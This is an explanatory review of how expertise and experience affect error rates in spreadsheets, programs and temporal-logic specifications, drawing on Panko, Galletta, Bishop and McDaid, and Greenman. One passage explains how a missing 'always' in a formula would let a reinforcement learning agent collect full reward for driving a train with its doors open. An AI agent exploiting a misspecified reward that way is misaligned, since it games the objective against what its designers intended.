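# Expertise, experience and error rates in spreadsheets, code and formal specifications

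## What counts as expertise, and what counts as an error

People write spreadsheets, computer programs and formal specifications in an exact notation, and a machine then carries them out as written. Psychologists and software researchers have counted the errors in such work for decades, partly to find out whether people who know more, or who have practised longer, make fewer of them.

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must or must not do. Engineers use specifications to check designs, and AI researchers now also use them as goals. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and that reward can be computed directly from a specification's formula. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train simulated robots this way in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning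 with Formal Specification Objectives*. The simplest reward they describe is a yes-or-no signal for whether the whole run satisfied the specification. If someone writes the wrong formula, the agent learns the wrong task. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people understand one specification language, warn that a tool will "blindly apply" whatever property it receives, whether or not it is what the writer meant.

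Proving that a program meets its specification used to take specialists years. That is changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected proofs to become easier to produce, but pointed out that it would still take expertise to know whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He thinks writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof, and that the risk of AI assistants losing meaning when they translate between English and a formal language is manageable. He may be right, but that depends on how often experts make mistakes in specifications, which researchers can measure.

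### Kinds of expertise

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson defined expertise as whatever sets experts apart from beginners and people with less experience, including their personal traits, what they know and what they can do. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, start from that definition and treat expertise as specific to a task, with some carry-over from related tasks. Software development mostly lacks the standard tasks and objective criteria that identify experts in chess, so researchers use proxies they can count, and these proxies measure different things.

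Career experience is the number of years someone has spent in an occupation. Project experience is the time, or the number of changes, a developer has contributed to one body of code. A programmer with twenty years in the industry has no project experience on the first day of a new job. *Evaluating the Impact of Developer Experience on Code Quality*, by Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo, reviewed 18 studies. Fifteen used project experience, measured for example by the time between a developer's first and last contribution, the number of contributions, or the net number of lines added. Only three used years in the industry, collected by questionnaire.

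The same review counts years at college as career experience. It seems better to treat formal education separately, since a degree in logic and ten years of shipping software teach different things. Other kinds of expertise are skill with the tool or notation (knowing what a spreadsheet function does or what a logical symbol means) and domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject that the model or program is about.

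An accountant who has never used a spreadsheet knows which costs belong in this year's profit but may not know that a formula's references change when someone copies it down a column. A spreadsheet expert who has never studied accounting has the opposite problem. Both are experts, but they would probably make different errors.

Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students to look for up to two planted errors in each of six small spreadsheets. On average, participants found only about 55% of the errors. The accountants did better than the students on accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts did no better than novices on formula errors, although they worked faster. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time.

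Years of experience are an unreliable measure of expertise. Baltes and Diehl surveyed 335 developers in three samples. In two samples, more experienced developers rated their own expertise higher. In the third, where the median experience was 35 years, that relationship disappeared. Self-ratings are a weak measure too, so these results are better evidence about the measures than about the developers. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, similarly states that beyond the first several years, differences between individuals probably matter more than differences in experience. It also cites an experiment in which professionals wrote no better code than students when using a method that was new to them. A veteran safety engineer may well be just as new to formal logic.

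### Errors and how to count them

Panko (2008) notes in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* that calling something an error requires a standard to judge it against. In an experiment, the researcher usually has the correct answer. For a formal specification, the standard is what somebody wanted, and people express that in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. For example, Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that a light would be on now or later. Some people wrote a formula that also required the light to be off at first, which is a fair reading of the English, and the researchers gave such answers a separate label.

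The error rate is the number of errors per unit of work, such as per line of code or per formula written. For spreadsheets, the usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an error. It is typically a few percent, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016). The rate depends on how errors and cells are counted. Panko counts an error once, in the cell where it occurs, even if the author copies that cell or other cells depend on it. In one experiment, described in *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) divided by the number of cells in a model solution. The students tended to use fewer cells, so dividing by their own cell counts would have given a higher rate for the same number of errors.

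To compare two groups on the same task, divide one rate by the other:

error ratio = novices' error rate ÷ experts' error rate

An error ratio of 1 means that experience made no difference. In an earlier experiment that Panko ran with Richard Halverson, general business students working alone had a cell error rate of 5.5%, and accounting and finance students 3.1%. If the second group counts as the experts, the error ratio is 5.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.8. That is a solid advantage, but the better group still got about one cell in 32 wrong, and an error rate can be too high for the job even when the ratio is large.

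Avoiding errors and finding them are separate abilities. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a person checking the work finds. In a 1984 study that Panko's taxonomy draws on, C. M. Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as miscalculating, and the students caught 83% of these as they worked. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them. Each type therefore made up 29% of the errors left in the finished work. Someone who inspects only the finished work can't tell whether an expert made fewer errors or caught more of them.

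Speed is a separate measure of expertise. Galletta's spreadsheet experts were faster but no better at finding formula errors. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) similarly found that years of experience were associated with higher productivity among Java and C++ developers, but not with better software quality. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, notes that error rates rise as people work faster, so an expert who uses the time saved to do more work, rather than to check it, could lose some of the advantage.

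Researchers also sort errors by type. Panko and Halverson's scheme, one of two that come up repeatedly, sorts them by what is wrong in the spreadsheet. A mechanical error is a typing or pointing error, such as clicking on the wrong cell. A logic error is an incorrect formula that results from choosing the wrong method or expressing the right one wrongly. An omission is something missing from the model.

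The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason looked instead at what went wrong in the person. If the plan itself was wrong, that is a mistake. If the plan was right but the execution failed, it is a slip when the failure was in a physical action such as typing, and a lapse when it was in memory. (Greenman and colleagues use "mistake" more loosely, for any wrong answer, and reserve "misconception" for a wrong idea behind it.)

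The schemes divide the same errors differently. In a collection of spreadsheets by 82 people, mechanical errors made up 41% of all errors. Panko reclassified these as slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses occurred when people read a series of unit costs and had to remember them. Omissions are harder to reclassify. Somebody who leaves out a cost may have forgotten it or may have believed that it didn't belong, and the finished spreadsheet looks the same either way. This ambiguity complicates the question of expertise, because learning more accounting should correct the false belief, but there is no obvious reason why it should prevent the forgetting.

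### Formal specifications and temporal logic

Turning an intention into a formula is called authoring. Validation is the job of judging whether the formula, if satisfied, would secure what people intended. A common language for both is linear temporal logic (LTL). It treats a run of a system as a sequence of moments, at each of which simple statements such as "the door is open" are true or false. To the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" it adds four basic operators:

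| Formula | Read as | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G x | always x | x is true now and at every later moment |
| F x | eventually x | x is true at least once, now or later |
| X x | next x | x is true at the next moment |
| x U y | x until y | y is true at some moment, and x is true at every moment before it |

*SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from specifications, uses "always", "eventually" and "until" in this sense. The formula "x U y" requires y to happen eventually, while the English word "until" is somewhat vague on this point. A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first moment of a run. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, the formula "a" constrains the first moment and "G a" constrains every moment.

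That last rule is easy to forget. Take a driverless train and the sentence "Whenever the door is open, the engine is off." With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", a correct formula is

G(open → ¬engine)

and a plausible wrong one is

open → ¬engine

The wrong one looks like a faithful translation, since the English sentence contains no separate word "always". Now suppose the train behaves like this:

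| Moment | Door | Engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | closed | on |
| 2 | open | on |
| 3 | open | on |

This run violates the correct formula at moment 2 but satisfies the wrong one, which concerns only moment 1, when the door is closed and the "if" part is false. An agent rewarded for satisfying the wrong formula would get full reward for driving with the doors open, as long as they were closed at the start. A syntax check would not catch the error, because the formula is well-formed. Leaving out an "always" was the most common error that Greenman and colleagues found when people translated English into LTL. It is an omission in Panko's terms, and in Reason's it could be a lapse or a mistake by someone who thinks that LTL formulas apply at all times unless otherwise stated.

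Specialists' own descriptions can drift from their formulas too. Brozovich and colleagues give this example:

F(A ∧ X(F(B ∧ X(F(C))))) ∧ G(¬D)

They explain it as an agent having to "loop around" the places A, B and C in order while avoiding D. The formula requires one pass through A, B and C but doesn't require the agent to repeat it. This is probably loose wording rather than a wrong objective, since their setup resets after each completed pass, but someone reading only the formula would not learn that the agent should go round again.

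Signal temporal logic (STL) is a relative of LTL that adds time intervals and numerical quantities. An STL formula can require, for example, that a robot's speed fall below some limit within two seconds. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses STL with learning agents.

### What comparisons of novices and experts can show

Researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of accounting, so comparisons of novices with professionals are quasi-experiments, in which existing groups do the same task. Such a comparison can show whether the groups differ, which may be all an employer needs to know, but not that years of practice caused the difference. Careless people may have left the profession early, or the professionals may have had better teachers. The comparison can also underestimate the benefit of practice, for instance if busy professionals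 put less effort into an artificial test than students do.

Greenman and colleagues found that 29 researchers made fewer errors than students on a logic course, but the two groups were tested under different conditions. The 2021 students answered 19 questions as coursework, while the researchers were unpaid volunteers who each got a random nine questions from the same pool. Between the two tests, Greenman and colleagues reworded some unclear questions and improved the layout of others, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers were also not necessarily LTL experts. All 29 had some prior exposure to LTL, but Greenman and colleagues deliberately did not ask them to rate their expertise.

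A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that experts have no advantage, because a small study can fail to detect one. Suppose that ten novices and ten experts each build a spreadsheet, and that four novices and two experts get it wrong. The experts failed half as often, but if the two groups were equally reliable, luck would still produce a split at least this uneven about 63% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant. With a hundred people in each group and the same proportions, luck would produce such a split less than 1% of the time.

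Panko's 2016 paper cites Galletta and colleagues as finding that spreadsheet experience "had no impact on error yield". But Galletta and colleagues reported in their abstract that both kinds of expertise they studied contributed to the rate at which people found errors, and that spreadsheet experts failed to outperform novices specifically on formula errors. The study split sixty people by the two kinds of expertise into four groups averaging fifteen, and a comparison of that size could easily miss a real but moderate advantage.

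## Spreadsheet experiments: building models and checking them

### Building a spreadsheet from a word problem

In most experiments on building spreadsheets, the researcher describes a small business problem in words, participants turn it into a spreadsheet, and the researcher compares their work with a correct solution. The comparison reveals omissions as well as wrong formulas. Auditing a company's spreadsheet is harder because there is usually no correct solution to compare it with.

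Brown and Gould ran one of the earliest of these experiments in 1987, with nine IBM employees who each built three spreadsheets. Kruck and Sheetz report in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* that the employees had one to five years of experience, which was a lot when the first popular spreadsheet program was eight years old. Twelve of the 27 spreadsheets (44%) contained errors other than omissions. With omissions included, 17 contained errors (63%), and all nine employees had made at least one.

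Brown and Gould filmed the participants and recorded their keystrokes, so they could see how errors arose. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, list 15 errors that led to wrong numbers. Eleven were in formulas, three were typing errors and one was a rounding error. The participants did little planning before they started and thought the problems were simpler than their usual work.

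They also thought their spreadsheets were accurate, giving an average answer of "quite confident", or four on a five-point scale (Panko 2003, *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*). Because that could mean only moderate confidence, Panko asked students in his own experiment to estimate the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who had each built an income statement alone gave an average estimate of 18%, but 86% of them had made an error.

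In Brown and Gould's experiment, people with a few years of practice were unreliable even on small problems. The experiment can't show whether practice helped, because no novices did the same problems. Undergraduates have since done better than 63% on some tasks and worse on others, mostly because the tasks differed.

### The wall task

In 1996, Panko designed a problem that needs almost no specialist knowledge. The user must prepare a bid to build a wall in either lava rock or brick. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot and lava rock $3, and the bid must add 30% to the expected cost.

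For the brick wall, the calculation goes like this:

labour: 3 days × 8 hours × 2 people × $10 × 1.2 = $576

materials: 20 × 6 × 2 cubic feet × $2 = $480

bid: ($576 + $480) × 1.3 = $1,373

Panko's model solution has 25 cells. Of 72 undergraduates who built the model at home, 27 got it wrong. They made only 30 errors, a cell error rate of 1.7%, and 11 of the 30 were the same omission, forgetting that the crew had two people. That error halves the labour cost and reduces the brick bid to $998. Avoiding it requires no training in accounting or construction. The students had all the information and mostly rated the problem as easy.

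Panko and Sprague (1998) gave the wall task to three groups that differed in experience. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists the results:

| Group | People | Models with an error | Cell error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA (business master's) students with little experience | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

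Panko correctly reports no significant difference in error rates across the groups, but this is easy to misread. The experienced students' cell error rate was half the undergraduates', an error ratio of 2. However, there were only 17 experienced students, and 24% of 17 is four people.

The study could have missed a large difference. The experienced students' true share of wrong models could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points higher than the undergraduates' to 29 points lower (this is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data). Even if experience halved the share of wrong models, from 35% to about 18%, a study with 102 people in one group and 17 in the other would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of finding one, the true share among experienced students would have to be about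 5%.

Counting errors rather than wrong models gives a slightly clearer comparison. At the undergraduates' rate, 17 people each building a 25-cell model would make about nine errors, but the experienced group made about five. At that rate, five or fewer errors would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The best single estimate from this study is therefore that experience roughly halved the error rate, though the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

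According to Kruck and Sheetz, the published analysis compared undergraduates (37% of models wrong) with all the MBA students together (30%), and the difference was not significant either. Most of those MBA students had little experience, so grouping them together made any effect of experience even harder to detect.

Also, 250 hours is only about six weeks of full-time work. The experienced students may have been well past the beginner stage, but the study provides little evidence about people who have built financial models for a decade.

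### What knowledge of accounting adds

Some of Panko's other experiments used a harder problem, in which people had to prepare a projected income statement for a company. In Panko and Halverson (1996), *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, the model solution had 42 cells, half of them formulas. Here are the results for people working alone:

| Group | People | Models with an error | Cell error rate |
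| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates, excluding accounting and finance majors | 42 | 79% | 5.6% |
| All MBA students | 49 | 57% | 1.0% |
| MBA students with more than 250 hours' experience (630 on average) | 16 | 56% | 0.9% |

The experienced MBA students had about one-sixth the cell error rate of the undergraduates. Practice with spreadsheets can't explain much of that difference, because the MBA students as a whole did almost as well as the experienced ones, even though two-thirds of them had less practice.

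The figures for the MBA students are also slightly inconsistent. If nine of 16 models (56%) contained an error, there were at least nine errors in 16 × 42 = 672 cells, which is 1.3%, not 0.9%. Perhaps Panko and Halverson counted cells differently for this group. With an error rate of at least 1.3%, the error ratio is at most about 4.

The MBA students did much better than the undergraduates here, although inexperienced MBA students were no better than undergraduates at the wall task. A plausible explanation is that an income statement requires some accounting, unlike the wall task, and MBA students have usually studied accounting. But they are also older and may have had more practice with this kind of problem at work, so the comparison can't show whether accounting knowledge made the difference.

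In Panko and Halverson's comparison by undergraduate major, accounting and finance students also made errors in a smaller share of cells (3.1%) than general business students (5.5%). In a later experiment that Kruck and Sheetz summarise, 65% of the accounting and finance students' models were wrong, compared with 79% of the models by other business students working alone.

Panko thought that a lack of accounting knowledge was almost certainly part of the reason for what he and Halverson called Cassandra errors, which are logic errors that are hard to prove to someone else even after you have noticed them. An example might be charging a cost to the wrong year, which looks reasonable to somebody who doesn't know the rule. Domain knowledge seems likely to help most with these errors, because the person who makes one can't recognise it by rereading the formula.

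But domain knowledge removed less than half of the errors. The accounting students' error rate of 3.1% was still higher than the 2.2% for Panko and Sprague's undergraduates on the wall task, which required almost no accounting knowledge. Simplifying the accounting also had a limited effect. For a study of overconfidence, Panko reworded an income statement task and removed a part about a capital purchase, which most students had got wrong, but students working alone still made errors in 4.6% of cells.

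These comparisons have the usual weakness of quasi-experiments, since people who choose to major in accounting may already be more careful with numbers. Taken at face value, knowing the subject reduced errors by a factor of about 1.8, close to the factor of 2 that Panko and Sprague's data suggest for spreadsheet experience, but the samples don't justify reading much into that similarity.

### How often a cell is wrong

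Panko averaged 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks, and got a cell error rate of 3.9%. His earlier list includes some much higher rates for experienced people. Olson and Nilsen found 21% among 14 experienced developers, and Lerch found about 10% among 21 experienced users from industry.

This isn't evidence that experts are worse than students, because both studies counted only errors in formulas, and counted them before people had a chance to correct them. The 21% also appears to be the share of formulas (12 of 56) that, according to Powell and colleagues, contained at least one keystroke more than necessary, and many of those may have ended up correct. The two studies do suggest that experienced people make many small errors while working, and that the accuracy of the finished spreadsheet depends heavily on how many they catch.

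The error rate in spreadsheets that companies rely on would be more useful to know. Panko's summary of field audits gives an average of 5.2%, but Powell and colleagues make a good case against using that figure. Thirty of the 43 spreadsheets behind it came from a firm that reviewed financing models. The firm reported that its auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of distinct formulas in initial drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. An issue isn't necessarily an error, and the revisions presumably removed many of the errors.

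Error rates in other audits vary widely. Clermont and colleagues examined three large workbooks from one industrial firm and found error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. A three-person team at the telephone company NYNEX found errors in 1.2% of the cells of a large budgeting model. Powell and colleagues conclude that errors are common in working spreadsheets but that nobody can give a reliable average rate. They are also wary of applying laboratory rates to companies, since laboratory spreadsheets are small, built quickly by one person and rarely used again.

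Even a low rate causes trouble when a result depends on many cells. If the chance of an error in each cell is e, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N cells is wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^N

Panko used this formula in 1996 but overstated its result. He wrote that with an error rate of 1%, an error would be close to certain in a chain of only ten or twenty cells. The formula gives a probability of 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty, and it takes about 300 cells to reach 95%.

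Here is what the formula gives for the cell error rates of Panko and Sprague's experienced students and undergraduates:

| Cells that the result depends on | Error rate of 1.1% | Error rate of 2.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 24% | 43% |
| 100 | 67% | 89% |
| 500 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The figure in the 25-cell row is close to the result for the experienced students, 24% of whom got the model wrong. It is somewhat too high for the undergraduates, 35% of whom got it wrong, as you would expect if errors cluster, with a few people making several each.

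Halving the error rate therefore helps a lot in a small model. In a large one, it halves the number of errors to find, which saves work and probably limits the damage, but the finished model will almost certainly contain an error whether a novice or an experienced person built it. For large models, much of the benefit of expertise has to come from checking.

### Accountants and spreadsheet experts as checkers

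Galletta and colleagues distinguished domain errors, such as misunderstanding depreciation (spreading an asset's cost over its useful life), from device errors, such as pointing the depreciation function at the wrong cell. In their experiment, the accountants did better than the students on domain (accounting) errors. Spreadsheet experts were faster than novices but no better on device (formula) errors.

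Accounting knowledge did not make people any faster. According to Panko, none of the 60 participants found every error.

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, found a different result for formula errors. They recruited 13 professionals who used spreadsheets at work: eight accountants, two financial analysts, an actuary and two software developers. The novices were 34 second-year accounting and finance students. Everyone received the same three-sheet workbook with 42 planted errors and had to correct the errors, not just point them out.

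| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerical, such as misspellings | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Violation of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals took 28 minutes on average and the students 36. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), a second paper by Bishop and McDaid on the same experiment, reports that the differences between the groups were statistically significant for formula errors and rule violations, but not for data entry and clerical errors. Neither group corrected many of the spelling errors.

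Bishop and McDaid also put the professionals' advantage on formula errors at up to 25%, by comparing the 79% that the professionals found with the 54% that Howe and Simkin's 228 students found in a nearly identical workbook in 2006. Bishop and McDaid's own students are a better comparison because they had the same workbook and instructions as the professionals, and the gap between those two groups was 16 percentage points. The professionals missed 21% of the formula errors and these students missed 37%, about 1.8 times as many.

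The professionals received the workbook by email and had no time limit, while the students did the task in a one-hour class. The students needed only 36 minutes on average, so the limit probably didn't affect most of them. The professionals had also agreed individually to take part, and people who are bad at spreadsheets may be more likely to decline.

### Does self-rated expertise explain the disagreement?

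Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta and colleagues found no advantage for experts on formula errors because they relied on people's own reports to decide who was a spreadsheet expert. If many of the self-described experts weren't experts and some of the novices underrated themselves, both groups would be mixed, and any real difference between experts and novices would look smaller.

Panko's 1996 wall experiment gives some support to the idea that self-rated expertise doesn't predict spreadsheet errors. Students who made errors rated their spreadsheet expertise just as highly as those who didn't. However, all the students had the same major, and 89% rated themselves four or higher on a seven-point scale, so there was little variation in expertise to detect. They were also building spreadsheets, and the relationship could be different for checking them.

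Galletta's self-described experts were faster, which they wouldn't have been if the labels were meaningless. This counts against the explanation that the self-ratings failed to identify experts. Bishop and McDaid could reply that people know how familiar a program feels, and familiarity makes them quick, but they don't know how good they are at spotting a bad formula. That seems quite plausible, but it is a narrower claim than the original explanation.

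Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, put a spreadsheet with seven errors on the web and asked 12 professionals and 26 students to find them. People who reported more years of using Excel found more errors, and the improvement seemed steepest after four or five years. Years of use are easier to report accurately than expertise, which may be why they predicted error detection when ratings of expertise didn't.

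It is weak evidence, however. Purser and Chadwick recruited participants by asking people to forward an email, and discarded the responses of anyone who found no errors at all. From their percentages, only four of the 38 people had used Excel for more than ten years, so the top of the curve could easily be luck. (The professionals were not noticeably humble, incidentally. Five in six believed that the spreadsheets they used were free of errors, compared with about two in three students.)

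A more mundane explanation for Galletta's result is that the experiment had small groups and gave an imprecise measure of each person's skill at finding formula errors. Each participant saw at most 12 errors, only some of them in formulas, whereas Bishop and McDaid's participants each had 26 formula errors to find. A score out of 26 measures ability much more precisely than a score out of about six.

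The professionals may also have benefited from domain knowledge, since 11 of the 13 worked in finance or accounting. Bishop and McDaid answer that their workbook required little or no domain knowledge and that the students were studying accounting anyway. In their follow-up experiment, eight fourth-year software development students corrected 63% of the formula errors in the same workbook, just as the accounting students had. This is some evidence that the formulas required little accounting knowledge, although the software students' programming skills may have made up for a lack of it.

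Bishop and McDaid are probably right that professionals find more formula errors than students, but there is less reason to accept their explanation of why Galletta found otherwise. To settle that, an experiment would need to collect self-ratings, work histories and skill test scores from the same people. Howe and Simkin looked for student characteristics that predicted detection of each type of error and found no significant ones, but few students have long experience.

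### What the professionals did differently

Bishop and McDaid embedded a small program in the workbook that recorded which cells people selected and for how long. They counted a cell as inspected if somebody edited it or selected it for more than 0.3 seconds. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells inspected accounted for over 60% of the variation between participants. Professionals inspected more cells than students did. Both groups tended to check the first formula in a row or column of copies and skip the rest, and students did this more.

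Thoroughness may not be the main reason professionals do better, because novices who inspected more cells corrected few additional errors in an experiment by Bishop and McDaid. They randomly assigned 16 software development students to work with or without a tool that highlighted cells they had not yet inspected. Students with the tool covered 90% of the cells and corrected 62% of the errors, compared with 64% and 59% for students without it. Both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors.

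With eight people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a large increase in coverage produced very little improvement. The correlation in the first experiment therefore probably arose partly because capable or motivated people both look at more cells and understand more of what they see. Selecting a cell for a third of a second is also a very loose definition of inspecting it.

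One planted error was in a formula meant to warn when spending exceeded $70,000. The instructions stated that limit, but the formula used 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell exactly twice, and none of them fixed it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the formula's logic straight away and so didn't read the number carefully. With only 13 professionals, the students' higher rate may be due to chance, but experience gave the professionals no large advantage on this error.

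The other formula, on the projections sheet, was

='Office Expenses'!F10*4

and should have been

='Office Expenses'!F18

The formula refers to the wrong cell. It also multiplies by four to turn a quarterly figure into a yearly one, although the figure in the correct cell is already yearly. Among the professionals, 38% corrected the formula, compared with 12% of the students. Another 46% of the professionals noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly, and most of them fixed the reference but left the multiplication in.

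Experience seems to have helped here. Although 84% of professionals detected a problem, most of them still left a wrong number in the spreadsheet. An experiment in which people only had to point out suspicious cells would have recorded a high detection rate but not these remaining errors.

### Errors that experienced people miss

Detection rates vary widely between errors, which averages like 72% don't show. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, summarised by Panko, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and half of the errors had detection rates below 40%. Nobody found all 14, and more than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors.

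Anderson's developers did worse than Bishop and McDaid's professionals, who corrected 79% of formula errors. The most likely reason is that the errors were harder or the spreadsheet had a less familiar form, since nothing suggests that the developers were less capable. Panko averaged the results of nine checking experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, and got a detection rate of 60%. That average depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, so a professional may not find 60% or 70% of the errors in another spreadsheet.

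Anderson's study included no novices, so it can't be used to estimate the error ratio. It does show that experienced checkers can miss more than the occasional subtle error.

In all of these experiments, somebody else planted the errors. In practice, people often check their own work. Purser and Chadwick found that more than 85% of their participants had developed the spreadsheets they used. Panko tested this kind of checking in a 1996 experiment by giving students 20 minutes of instruction on debugging and then having them check their own wall models. Of the 19 students whose models were incorrect, three found and fixed the error.

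That is a detection rate of 16%, far below the usual figures for planted errors. This is probably partly because the students had already caught their easier errors while building, leaving mostly omissions and logic errors. Panko also suspects that the thinking that produced an error keeps the person from seeing it later. Either reason could apply to professionals, but the experiment tested only undergraduates, with no experienced group for comparison.

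Practice at checking spreadsheets may be more useful than general experience. In experiments by Teo and Lee-Partridge, which Powell and colleagues review, people became better at locating errors as they practised. They improved more on logic and omission errors, which people otherwise tend to miss, than on mechanical ones. The practice took place within the experiments, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to very different spreadsheets.

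Telling people what kinds of errors exist seems to help less. Purser and Chadwick gave some of their professionals a second spreadsheet together with a classification of error types. The share of errors they found fell from 48% to 41%. They got better at noticing bad design, such as a number typed directly into a formula, and worse at finding wrong values. Only seven professionals did the second exercise, and the spreadsheet was different, so the classification may not have caused the drop.

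### A knowledge test compared with years of use

If years of use and self-ratings are both poor guides, a direct test of what people know could be a better one. Klobas and McGill (2004) developed a test with 25 multiple-choice questions in *Spreadsheet Knowledge*. Nine cover features of the program, such as what an absolute cell reference is. The other 16 cover planning, testing and documenting a spreadsheet, and what makes one good.

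The participants were 159 members of the public, aged 14 to 77, who had used spreadsheets for between less than a year and 21 years. Each person took the test and then built a spreadsheet to compare the prices of three car rental companies. Two experienced developers independently rated the quality of every spreadsheet on 20 points, and their ratings agreed well. Test scores correlated with rated quality at 0.44 and so accounted for 19% of the variation in quality.

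In earlier research that Klobas and McGill cite, McGill found no relationship between experience and spreadsheet quality in 2002. This is slightly odd, because people with more experience scored higher on the test. Those with less than two years' experience averaged 10.2 out of 25, those with two to five years 13.8, and those with five years or more 15.3.

The results can be reconciled. The averages and spread that Klobas and McGill give imply that experience accounts for about 19% of the variation in test scores, a correlation of roughly 0.44. If years of use improve a spreadsheet only by adding to what the person knows, the correlation between years and quality should be about 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19. A study of 159 people would miss a correlation that small about a third of the time. So years of use may well help a little, mainly through what people learn in that time.

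It is less clear whether the test predicts accuracy, because Klobas and McGill did not count errors. The raters judged things like whether errors would be easy to identify. Their list came from a questionnaire by Rivard and colleagues, and so did some of the test's questions. Someone who agrees with Rivard about what a good spreadsheet looks like will tend to score well on both the test and the ratings, which could inflate the correlation.

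An experiment by Kruck, also in the review by Powell and colleagues, makes the link to accuracy more believable. An expert rated students' spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from outputs. The best-rated spreadsheets averaged four errors and the worst-rated averaged 24. Kruck also gave some students written advice on planning the layout, on keeping formulas simple or on testing. These groups averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 errors, while students without advice averaged 6.4. This is more direct evidence that knowing how to build a spreadsheet reduces errors. However, Panko reports that in his own unpublished study, putting all the assumptions in a separate section made almost no difference.

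A knowledge test probably predicts accuracy better than years of use do, but the evidence is based on ratings of quality, and none of these studies compared the two predictors against a count of errors. The correlation of 0.44 would probably be lower among professionals, whose knowledge varies less than that of a sample that included both teenagers and people with two decades of practice.

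## Programming experiments and training records

Experiments on programming can cover longer experience than most spreadsheet experiments, because many programmers have written code full-time for years and researchers can test their programs automatically. Early experiments found that experienced programmers made far fewer errors than beginners. Studies that compared working professionals with each other mostly haven't found such an advantage for the more experienced ones.

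### Beginners, experts and advanced students

In 1985, Wiedenbeck tested ten expert programmers and ten novices on spotting syntax errors and recognising what short, standard pieces of code do. The experts were about 25% faster and their error rates were 40% lower, so the novices' error rates were about 1.7 times the experts'. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues (2017), reports that the experts had 11,000 hours of experience and the novices 200. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, by Shrikanth and colleagues, gives 20,000 and 500 hours for the same experiment. By either account, the experts had at least 40 times as much practice, so a ratio of 1.7 seems fairly modest. It is close to the ratios of 1.8 and 2 from the spreadsheet experiments.

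Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich (1983), in *Cognitive Strategies and Looping Constructs*, found a much larger difference between students at different levels. They asked 280 students to write a program that reads whole numbers until it reaches 99999, then prints the average of the numbers before it. The novices were three-quarters of the way through a first programming course, the intermediates were taking a second, and the advanced students were juniors and seniors in upper-level courses. The program was correct for 19% of novices, 49% of intermediates and 83% of advanced students, so novices were nearly five times as likely as advanced students to get it wrong.

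About half the students used Pascal, the language they had been learning, in which the standard solution goes like this:

```
read the first number
while the number is not 99999:
    add it to the total, and add 1 to the count
    read the next number
```

Most students preferred to read a number and process it in the same pass through the loop, which is awkward in Pascal. They often included 99999 in both the total and the count. Given 4, 6 and 99999, a program with that error prints about 33,336 instead of 5.

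Students who used the standard pattern rarely went wrong, whatever their level. It worked for all eight novices who used it, 16 of 18 intermediates and 16 of 18 advanced students. Use of the pattern rose with level, from 8 of 34 novices to 18 of 39 intermediates and 18 of 23 advanced students. These totals leave out students whose programs followed no recognisable strategy, all of whom got the problem wrong. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from learning this pattern rather than from becoming more careful in general.

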